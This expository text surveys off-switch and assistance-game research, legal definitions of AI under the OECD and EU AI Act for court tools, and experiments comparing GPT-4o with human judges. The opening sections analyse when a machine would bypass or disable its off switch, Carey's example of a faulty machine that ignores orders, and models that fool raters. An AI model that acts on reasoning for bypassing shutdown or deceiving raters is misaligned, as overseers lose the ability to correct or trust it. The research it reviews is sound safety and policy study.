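*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine has three options for a proposed action. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the person either allows it or switches the machine off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the action's value as randomly drawn and shown only to the person, while the machine has only the probabilities of the possible values.

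Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Then:

- acting: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4
- switching off: 0
- deferring to a person who never errs: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring beats acting by 3 points on average, because the person removes a 30% chance of losing 10 points. The machine leaves the switch alone because the person's choice is evidence about the objective, not because a rule requires it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never makes mistakes, deferring is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

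A machine that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring to a person. Deferring is also worth 10 if the person never makes mistakes, and less if they might. A machine built on the standard model is in this position because it takes its written objective as settled, so it has no reason to treat a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence about that objective.

People do make mistakes. Suppose the person errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The person then allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth:

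0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.3 × *e* × (−10) = 7 − 10*e*

The error rate *e* must be below 0.3 for this to exceed the 4 points for acting. If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 2 points, and the machine would do better to ignore them. The same calculation shows that if the action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half, deferring beats acting when *e* is less than 1 − *p*. The person must therefore be less likely to err than the machine is to be wrong about the action.

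Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. But a single error rate describes most adults poorly, because they make more mistakes about trivial matters than about important ones. In the model Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the person allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 5, the person errs about 12% of the time when 10 points are at stake and about 45% of the time when 1 point is. At the odds above, the machine should defer to this person on the 10-point decision and act alone on the 1-point decision.

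*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines several other models of imperfect judgment and finds that, with a fallible person, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Uncertainty is not enough, however, if the person presses the switch at random.

A designer could try to guarantee deference by making the machine uncertain about everything, but such a machine would have no basis for choosing which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem grows with the number of actions available to the machine. Deferring also takes the person's attention. In the example, deferring to a person who never makes mistakes stops being worthwhile once the interruption subtracts 3 points, and a tool that asks a judge about every line of every file could easily take more time than it saves.

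### When the machine's model of people is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the machine's odds are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen if they are not. In its game, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one. The risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 points or −50, depending on what the person values. In one case out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine value the bad outcome at +54.

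The faulty machine is uncertain about the person's objective, as Russell's second principle requires, but it considers only the values 2 and 54. Both are better than 1, so no instruction will change its choice. In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and the risky action is harmful, for an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points. The other 95% can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points, so the person expects a net loss whatever orders they give. Adding an off switch makes no difference if the machine decides whether to obey it.

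Carey then changes the design so that the machine must shut down when told to, regardless of its calculations. The person can now order the safe action and, if the machine disobeys, order a shutdown. This is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 points. The protection fails again if the machine can get around the switch. Carey would still rather depend on one small, verified piece of code than on all of a machine's beliefs about people, because an off switch is meant for cases where everything else has failed.

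Russell says the guarantees hold only under certain assumptions about the machine's starting probabilities. One natural assumption is that the machine gives the truth a nonzero probability. A designer could try to meet it by having the machine consider a wider range of possible objectives. Carey answers that no computer can reason over every objective, and that any shortcuts would also need to be free of errors. Carey's argument is stronger here, because an assessor can inspect a shutdown mechanism far more easily than a probability distribution over everything a person might want.

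Interest in the approach has continued despite the objection. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether a machine's freedom to disobey is desirable or a flaw, and describes two alternatives to uncertainty. A designer can adjust the rewards so that the machine is indifferent to shutdown, or build it to act as though shutdown will never happen. Carey tested a simple form of indifference and found it fragile, because the machine avoided the switch if doing so brought even a tiny gain. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game machine will shut down when it should, given four conditions. Few workplaces would meet both the condition that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and the condition that the machine knows what the person has observed.

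A wrong starting belief can do harm even without a programming error. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person wants one of two four-block shapes, A or B. For A, the next block has to go at the side. For B, one block goes at the side and one on top, in either order.

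Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts with a 70% belief in B. The person puts a block at the side. Someone working alone would always do this when building A and half the time when building B, so the robot's belief in A rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46. The robot still favours B, so it adds a block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put the block on top, the robot would have added one at the side, with the same result. Whenever the robot's initial belief in B is above two thirds, the person has no move that leads to A.

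Lazarski and Fernández Fisac correct this by having the robot assume that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could have shown it by building on top, so the robot now takes a block at the side as a sign of A. They prove that, for a certain class of games, this reasoning identifies the goal in a single step and gives the best possible result. Other researchers have worried that such a robot would misread people who are not trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds to people's actions more readily than a robot that treats them as working alone.

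### When the machine knows more than the person

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption and found that a machine may do better to bypass even a perfectly rational person. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the old or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

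| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user on version 1.0 should refuse, because agreeing would average (3 − 5)/2 = −1 points. A user on version 2.0 should agree, because that averages (−1 + 5)/2 = 2. Always asking therefore averages 1 point over both versions. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. It then scores 3, −1, 5 and 0 points in the four cases, an average of 7/4.

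The user is better off with the assistant that sometimes bypasses them. It is also the more beneficial machine by Russell's definition, although many people would expect a machine that serves their objectives to ask first. A court may well want a person to decide even when this lowers the expected score. The court must then count human control as an objective in its own right, because the definition does not automatically include it.

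Garber and colleagues prove that the person can safely make every decision if the machine can pass on everything it has observed. But in some games, giving the person only a little more information, or letting the machine send a short message, makes the best-performing machine defer less often. A summary for a busy judge is a short message of this kind, so adding one may not always strengthen the judge's control.

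The machine also defers less as it learns. The table repeats the off-switch calculation for a machine that becomes more confident that its action is worth +10 rather than −10.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a faultless person | Deferring wins if the person's error rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | below 30% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | below 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | below 1% |
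| 1 | 10 | 10 | never |

A defender of the approach can say that a machine that really knows what people want does not need them to check it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a machine with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences may lack a fact that the person has, which is another reason to wait. But they admit that their model is limited because the switch is the machine's only source of information. If there were others, a machine might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. From the outside, a machine that has learned enough looks just like one that is wrongly confident, so the table is reassuring only if somebody has checked its first column against results.

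Researchers also disagree about what a well-behaved machine should do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) compares two well-known lists of requirements. Nate Soares and colleagues wanted machines that tolerate or assist shutdown, do not deceive their programmers and tend to repair broken safety measures. Elliott Thornley wanted machines that shut down on request, neither prevent nor cause the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* ties the requirements to particular circumstances, and the toddler in the car is a good argument for doing so. The paper also drops Thornley's ban on causing shutdown requests, since a machine about to do something catastrophic perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

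### Assistance games at scale and today's language models

For years, researchers could solve only small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that has not seen the plan tries to help. The score rises with each correct block and falls with each wrong one. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard learning method, in which the assistant had to learn to guess the plan and to act on its guess at the same time. The resulting assistants did little or nothing, because most early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next moves, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose an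 action.

In simulation, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections, so when it had built the walls too high and the player broke one excess block, it removed the others. These are strong results, but a Minecraft house has a definite plan that the researchers can score block by block, and few human objectives are so well defined.

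*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-authored, studies a person and an assistant who play the same game many times while the person's preferences vary. They need one rule for what the person does given each preference, and another for how the assistant responds to each action. With only five preferences and five actions each, there are already 5^10, or nearly ten million, pairs of rules. The paper gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee. Over time, the players score at least about 63% of what the best pair of rules would have scored. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists think are different turn out to be the same. Particular games may be much easier. A more practical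 difficulty is that the guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too.

Developers train today's language models differently. After a model has learned to imitate text, they usually apply *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains it to produce the answers that human raters prefer. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes learning from preferences as a special case of the assistance game, in which the person's actions serve only to inform the machine about the reward. This special case lacks most of the full game's advantages. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that training on single answers discourages a model from asking what the user meant, and that a model can earn a high rating by fooling the rater. In an assistance game, a model gains nothing by fooling the person, because its score depends on what the person really wants. Laidlaw and colleagues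 sketch how to train a language model on such a game, but leave it for future work.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models without retraining them. In its method, REVOIR, a model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The model then simulates the likely answers to a clarifying question and estimates how much they would improve its action. It asks the question only if the improvement outweighs the trouble to the user, which is the off-switch calculation applied to asking a question.

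In a cooking test with simulated users who had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models did not weigh questions this way. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let these models reason for longer, the models generally asked fewer questions and seemed to spend the extra effort polishing an answer to what they assumed the user meant. Most of the models tested were small, such as GPT-5.4-mini, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, a court cannot assume that a model that reasons at length about an ambiguous instruction will check what the judge intended.

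*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes a way to train a model to increase the user's ability to bring about whatever they choose, rather than to work out what they want. The assistant completes text until a real decision arises, then stops. This avoids some of the difficulty of inferring objectives, but somebody still has to determine which decisions count as real.

### A definition of AI or a goal for it

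Russell presents his proposal as "a change in the definition of AI itself". It makes sense as a definition of the field. Medicine is the study of how to make people healthy, not of how to alter their bodies as effectively as possible, and AI could likewise be the study of how to build machines that serve people's objectives. But the proposal does not work as a test of whether a particular machine is AI, because the third statement defines which machines are beneficial, not which are intelligent. A thermostat reliably achieves its owner's objective and would pass, while a brilliant program with a harmful objective would fail, though nobody would deny that it was AI.

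For someone assessing a product, then, Russell's definition sets a goal, but the assessor still needs the older definitions to determine what kind of system the product is. Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation, for example, applies regardless of whose goals the system pursues. Legal definitions are similar. The OECD's covers systems with explicit or implicit objectives and does not require those objectives to be good.

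Russell rejects the standard model outright in his essays but is more cautious in his textbook. The two positions are compatible, because he treats the standard model as an extreme case of the new model, suitable when people can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly. People may come close to doing this for a program that assigns hearings to courtrooms, but not for one that recommends sentences.

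Even as a goal, the definition depends on people having objectives that a machine can identify, and Russell lists several reasons why identifying them is hard. Behaviour is imperfect evidence of what people want. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would wrongly conclude that a chess player who made a losing move wanted to lose. Preferences also change, so a machine has to serve either a person's current preferences or those the person will have in ten years. The easiest course for the machine might be to change people's preferences into ones that are simpler to satisfy.

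The basic assistance game also includes only one person. Russell imagines Harriet, who comes home hungry and asks her robot for dinner. The robot replies that it is leaving for Somalia, where people need help more urgently. It is serving human objectives, but not those of the person who bought it. In court, the parties usually want opposite results, so there is a dispute from the start about whose objectives count.

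## Legal definitions and which court tools they cover

To regulate AI, a legislature mainly needs a definition that vendors, courts and regulators can use to determine which products its rules cover. It does not have to settle whose objectives a machine should serve. Under European Union law, a court that buys a tool has to determine whether the tool is an AI system, whether its use counts as high-risk, and whether an exception applies.

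### The OECD's definition and its revision

Most legal definitions of AI start from one written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD adopted its definition of an "AI system" in May 2019 and revised it in November 2023.

| Part of the definition | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | "a machine-based system" |
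| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Activity | makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | infers from its input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| What the outputs can influence | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Variation | "varying levels of autonomy" | varying "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

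The 2019 version is based on Russell and Norvig's textbook, as the OECD's expert group acknowledged. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, compared the group's preparatory work with the textbook's third edition. The group's "AI system" is almost identical to the textbook's agent, but the OECD left out the textbook's requirement of rationality, so a system that chooses badly can still meet the definition.

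The OECD has explained each of the 2023 changes. It added "content" to make clear that the definition covers programs that generate text or images, an explanation that Karathanasis (2023) attributes to Stuart Russell. It replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are also real, since a system can act on them and receive signals back. "Adaptiveness" refers to systems that keep changing after delivery, such as voice recognition that adjusts to a speaker.

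For courts, the most important change in the OECD's 2023 definition is the removal of "human-defined" before "objectives". The OECD removed it because a system can have an objective that nobody wrote down. A self-driving car, for example, may follow traffic rules without containing any statement of their purpose, which is to protect lives. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. Under the 2019 wording, the vendor of a program trained on old rulings could have argued that the program was not an AI system because no person had defined its objective. The 2023 wording rules out this argument. The OECD's *What is AI?* still traces even implicit objectives back to the people who began the system's development, so the new wording does not imply that machines have purposes of their own.

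### Four kinds of objective

An explanatory memorandum from the OECD (2024) accompanies the revised definition, and it distinguishes four kinds of objective:

- *Explicit*: a developer writes the objective into the program, as when a scheduling program has to minimise the average wait for a hearing.
- *Implicit in rules*: people write down what the program must do but not why. A program with a rule to cancel fines for overstays of less than ten minutes contains nothing about the purpose of the grace period. Expertius, the Mexican pension adviser, works in a similar way.
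- *Implicit in training data*: the program learns to reproduce examples. A parking program that learned from old rulings would acquire the judges' habit of ignoring the grace period. The OECD warns that engineers may not know which objectives their data contain.
- *Not fully known in advance*: the system learns more about its objective from the people it works with. A drafting tool that adjusted to each judge's corrections would be an example, and so would a machine in an assistance game.

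An assessor can use this list to decide where to look for a tool's objectives, whether in the code, the rules, the past cases or the record of users' corrections. The assessor may have to look in more than one place. For example, a language model that drafts judgments has objectives implicit in its training and usually also follows written instructions from the vendor. A vendor who shows a court only the instructions has disclosed only part of the model's objectives.

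The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), which sets AI terminology for industry, still refers to human-defined objectives. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for such objectives. Read strictly, the standard would exclude a program whose objective is only implicit in its training data. A looser reading is more sensible, because somebody chose the data and decided what the program was for. A court that copies the standard's wording into a contract can avoid a dispute over which reading applies by also naming the product.

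### How the definitions came to agree

Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's work and, through it, from Russell and Norvig. The ISO standard refers to the OECD's 2019 work, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adapted its definition from both. EU legislators also built on the OECD's definition, which the OECD then revised partly to match the law the EU was negotiating. This agreement is convenient for vendors who sell in several countries, but it is weak evidence that the definition is good, because the bodies did not reach it independently.

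They also inherited its ambiguities. According to the OECD's 2019 document, an AI system consists of sensors, an operational logic and actuators, the parts that carry out its actions. Sun and colleagues point out that, read strictly, this excludes a program that calculates credit scores, because bank staff approve or refuse the loan. The document's diagram allows people to serve as actuators, which would include the program. A bail score raises the same problem, with the judge as the actuator. The strict reading is hard to defend because the published definition expressly includes recommendations.

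The line between an AI *model* and an AI *system* is also unclear, although EU law gives the providers of each different duties. Sun and colleagues propose that a model is the trained parameters and their architecture, while a system also includes other components, such as the interface. This distinction would help with a product like the one being tested in Los Angeles, which combines models from three companies. If the vendor rewrote the product's instructions for drafting memos, it would change the system but not the models.

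### The EU's test for an AI system

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act (2024) closely follows the revised OECD definition. It adds that a system "may" show adaptiveness after deployment, so a program that never changes can still qualify. Difficult cases depend on the word "infers". A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people but includes systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded. A hand-written legal adviser such as Expertius could therefore count as AI or not.

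In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on this definition. They exclude four groups of systems:

- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation
- basic data processing, such as sorting records by fixed instructions
- systems based on classical heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that people devised
- simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's value from a past average

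The Commission's examples of classical heuristics include a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by hand-made rules. The OECD, by contrast, uses IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to illustrate how a hand-built AI system can reason. Two nearly identical definitions can therefore cover different products when officials apply them. The OECD accepts that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software.

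### High-risk uses in courts

Most of the Act's duties for court tools apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. It also covers similar tools for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool falls under point 8(a) if it helps with either activity, even if it doesn't recommend a decision.

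The Commission distinguishes finding material from interpreting it. Point 8(a) generally does not cover a search engine that retrieves cases by keyword, but it covers a program that reads the facts of a case and suggests which precedents apply. Coverage also depends on the user. A program that a judge uses to analyse a claim is high-risk, but the same program is outside point 8(a) if its provider intends it only for the parties' lawyers.

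A provider can escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if the system meets one of four conditions. The court examples here are the Commission's, except the one about fines:

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Court tool that could qualify |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | A program that sorts new claims into contract, inheritance and so on |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | A proofreader that leaves the content of a judgment alone |
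| It detects departures from earlier decision patterns, and does not replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review | A program that flags a finished ruling with an unusually high fine |
| It performs a preparatory task | A program that only extracts facts from claims and groups similar ones |

None of these exceptions applies to a system that *profiles* people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, such as their behaviour. The program that flags unusual fines would lose its exception if it also evaluated the judges who imposed them. The Commission assesses connected tools together, so a vendor cannot gain an exception by splitting a drafting system into parts that look harmless. The provider makes the first assessment itself, so a court has good reason to ask for it in writing.

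Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Whether a system advises or decides therefore matters less to its classification than a vendor might expect.

The Act addresses deciding systems most clearly in recital 61, which states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides interpretation but does not create a prohibition by itself, and the Act's list of banned practices does not mention automated judging. Point 8(a) refers to systems that assist a judge, but it should also cover systems that replace one, since otherwise a system could escape the duties by taking over more of the decision.

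### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties for court tools do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies twice missed their deadline for the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

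According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, systems already on the market before the duties begin get a further grace period, and the amendment clarified its scope. The Act originally gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply. The definition of an AI system and the first bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

The Commission's reading of the high-risk rules is also provisional. The Commission presented the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 without a timetable for adopting them, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). Even the final version will not bind anyone, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

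### A bail score, a drafting tool and a transcription tool

| Tool | AI system under the OECD's definition? | AI system under the EU's? | High-risk in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points-based bail score | Yes, if a machine calculates it | Disputed | Yes, if it is an AI system |
| Language model that drafts judgments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transcription tool | Yes | Yes | No, if it only transcribes |

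Statisticians often build a bail score with *logistic regression*, which estimates from past cases how much each fact changes the odds of an outcome. For example, it might give a weight of 0.9 to a previous missed court date, 0.5 to a pending charge and 0.4 to having no fixed address, with a starting value of −2.3. The estimated chance of a missed date is then 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)), where *s* is the starting value plus the weights that apply. For a defendant with only a previous missed date, *s* is −1.4 and the chance is about 20%. To make the score easier to use, the statisticians divide the weights by 0.45 and round them, which gives 2, 1 and 1 points. The court then only has to add the points and look up the percentage in a table.

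The score can still count as AI under the OECD's definition even if the court calculates it with simple arithmetic. The OECD treats building a model from data as part of inferring how to generate outputs, and it lists simple classifiers among its examples of AI. However, the score is hard to call a machine-based system if a clerk adds up the points on paper.

Whether the EU's definition covers scores based on regression depends on a passage in the Commission's 2025 guidelines. The Commission names linear and logistic regression as well-established optimisation methods, and excludes systems that speed up or approximate such methods because they do not go beyond basic data processing. The more convincing reading is that this exclusion covers only software that helps with the mathematics, not a score that predicts what a person will do. Annex III lists credit scoring as high-risk, and lenders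 have long used logistic regression for it, so excluding every score based on regression would exempt many of the systems that legislators chose to regulate. But the guidelines are worded loosely enough for a vendor to argue for that broader exemption.

If the score is an AI system, its high-risk status is fairly clear. The Commission's draft lists scores that criminal courts use to predict reoffending under a separate entry, point 6(d), and allows them no exception because they profile defendants. A score that predicts only missed court dates fits that entry less well and probably falls under point 8(a), since it helps a judge apply the law on bail. It also involves profiling. The Act bans any system that predicts crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The Commission does not apply this ban to a score that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to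 a crime.

A language model that drafts judgments is the easiest of the three to classify. The Commission includes systems that draft only the reasoning, and it allows no exception for those that draft small-claims decisions. In the Shenzhen procedure, the judge reaches a preliminary decision before the model writes the reasons. This would probably not count in the EU as merely improving completed human work, because the judge has not yet written any reasons for the model to improve.

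General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. Because classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, a judge who privately asks a chatbot for a draft may be using a system that nobody has classified as high-risk. Article 25 of the Act partly closes this gap, since anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk counts as its provider. However, it is unclear whether one judge's request amounts to such a change.

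Speech recognition is a standard example of AI, so a transcription tool meets both definitions. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page of examples, places the tool outside point 8(a), although it acknowledges that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights. The tool could fall within point 8(a) if it also picked out the key arguments.

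The Commission also leaves out tools that build a chronology from the evidence because, in its view, they organise facts without evaluating them. Niall argues that summarising evidence and finding facts are a single job, which casts doubt on that distinction. If one witness dates a payment to March and a bank record dates it to May, a tool that shows only one date instead of both has gone beyond organising the evidence and made a finding.

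### Legal status and quality

These classifications don't depend on whether a tool gives good results. An excellent drafting tool still counts as high-risk, and a transcription tool stays outside that category even if it often drops the word "not". A clerk's paper version of the bail score may fall outside the Act, even though the same defendants would go to jail as with the software. The OECD warns that a simple system can still carry risk, and it deliberately leaves open in its definition who is liable for harm.

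According to the Commission, the high-risk duties are meant to ensure that systems "perform accurately and as intended", but the provider states what the system is intended to do. The parking program's close agreement with past rulings is good evidence of accuracy if its stated purpose is to predict the judges' decisions, but not if the purpose is to apply the bylaw. The Act also requires providers to examine their data and manage risks to fundamental rights. This might reveal the overlooked grace period, but only if somebody compares the rulings with the bylaw.

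A tool's quality can also change while its legal category stays the same. The OECD notes that when a system adapts after delivery, earlier assurances about its performance and safety may no longer hold, and suggests building automatic tests into the adaptation. A court whose drafting tool learns from judges' corrections would therefore need to repeat its checks as the tool changes, even if the tool was classified as high-risk from the start and passed every check on delivery.

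## Testing an AI judge by its likeness to human judges

Under the two human-centred definitions, an assessor compares an AI judge with human judges, either on its rulings and reasons (acting humanly) or on the steps that lead to them (thinking humanly). Both approaches have a practical advantage for courts. Human judges are the standard, so nobody has to define the right answer to a case, and most courts already have years of their judges' rulings on file.

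An assessor can check whether a program acts like a judge by running old cases through it and counting how often its rulings match the judges', as the court with the parking appeals did. The assessor can also ask experienced readers whether the program's opinions are as good as a judge's. The two checks can give different results, because a program may rule differently from most judges and still convince the readers that it is right.

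### Volokh's test

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, describes a detailed version of the second check, based on the Turing test. He calls it the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. It works as follows:

1. The program competes against, say, ten average performers of the job it would take over. A program for a trial court competes against ordinary trial judges, and one for the Supreme Court against respected appellate judges.
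2. All the contestants decide the same cases, perhaps ten of them, and write an opinion for each.
3. A panel of perhaps ten experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing which came from the program.
4. The panel members say whether each opinion persuaded them that its result was right.
5. The program passes if it persuades the panel at least as often as the average contestant does.

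With these numbers, each contestant's ten opinions receive 100 verdicts. If the average judge persuades the reader 70 times and the program 72 times, the program passes. It does not have to beat the best judge, since no court can hire only the best judges. But a contestant could lose ten verdicts by handling one case badly, so a court would need far more than ten cases before it could rely on a margin of two.

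Volokh's main principle is to evaluate the result, not the process. He chooses persuasion as the criterion because lawyers disagree about what is fair, wise or correct, and a single reader may find several results defensible. Each reader can still say whether an opinion convinced them, and this is a stricter test than whether they admired its craft. Volokh's reply to the worry that a program might persuade by trickery is that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled advocates. That experience helps them more with bad arguments than with missing facts. A panel that reads only the opinion cannot notice a document the opinion leaves out, so the panel needs the case file too.

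Volokh uses a different criterion for findings of fact. The contestants watch recorded testimony from cases in which the truth is known, perhaps because the organisers have held back a decisive piece of evidence, and the panel scores them on whether they get the facts right.

The test is also part of a longer plan, in which a program would begin as a staff attorney that drafts an opinion for each possible result and recommends the one it rates most persuasive. If judges almost never had to revise its drafts, and it also passed the blind test, the court could promote it from advising judges to deciding cases, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. The blind test is the more important condition because a low revision rate could mean either that the drafts are good or that judges have stopped checking them.

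### A war-crimes appeal decided by judges, students and GPT-4o

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) experimentally compares the rulings of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o with those of human judges. The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had given the same appeal to 31 US federal judges and later to 91 law students. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-4o.

The appeal came from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The tribunal had convicted a Yugoslav general of aiding war crimes by supporting the Bosnian Serb army, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied two things:

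- *Sympathy*: half the participants read about a defendant who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. The other half read about one who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.
- *Precedent*: half received an earlier decision that specific direction is unnecessary, which supports affirming the conviction. The other half received one that it is necessary, which supports reversing it.

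Combining them gives four versions of the case. Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times, for 100 runs in all, with some randomness in the model's answers. The gaps and regression results they report imply the following rates of affirming the conviction:

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Affirming | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
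| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o affirmed in 98% of runs when precedent supported affirming and in 76% when it supported reversing. The defendant's character made no significant difference. The students showed the same pattern, affirming 92% and 60% of the time. The judges, however, affirmed 93% of the time for the unsympathetic defendant and 56% for the sympathetic one. They also affirmed more often when precedent supported reversing, though this may be chance, since each version had only about eight judges.

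The model therefore followed precedent only in a relative sense, since it still upheld the conviction in three quarters of the runs in which precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran suggest that it may lean towards affirming because appeal courts usually affirm. The precedent was also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could depart from it without breaking any rule.

The model's conditions also differed from the judges'. The trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from summaries it had written. The 100 runs measure variation within one model, not differences among separate people like the 31 judges. When Posner and Saran later repeated the runs with the same settings, 24 of the 100 outcomes changed.

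Legal theorists call the two styles of judging *formalism* and *realism*. Formalists decide cases by legal rules and precedent alone. Realists hold that judges also weigh other considerations, and some think judges should. GPT-4o and the students decided as formalists here, and the judges as realists.

Posner and Saran take the model's likeness to students as a sign that it judged worse than the professionals, since few people think that students make better judges. But judges can be better than students overall, because of their experience with witnesses, procedure and difficult parties, and still be worse at setting aside a defendant's charm. The experiment shows that the model decided differently from the judges, which counts against it only if the judges were right to be swayed.

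### Attempts to make the model rule like a judge

Posner and Saran then tried six ways of instructing GPT-4o to rule more as the judges had.

| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict how 25 judges would vote | 17 or 18 votes to affirm in every version |
| Take sympathy into account, as real judges do | No effect of sympathy, and the effect of precedent disappeared |
| Read a famous legal thought experiment and predict how its five fictional judges would rule | Two affirmed, two reversed and one could not decide |
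| Decide by a given philosophy, such as legal realism | Affirmed every time |
| As a legal scholar, say whether the trial court was correct | A stronger effect of precedent, and an effect of sympathy |
| Imagine being a subject in a social science experiment | Same pattern as the original |

For the third and fourth instructions, they used only the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for affirming, where the model and the judges had differed most. The model could describe how a judge with another philosophy would rule, but it did not rule that way when told to adopt that philosophy. When told to be a realist, it gave social and practical reasons for upholding the conviction, as if realism meant explaining why the law is good.

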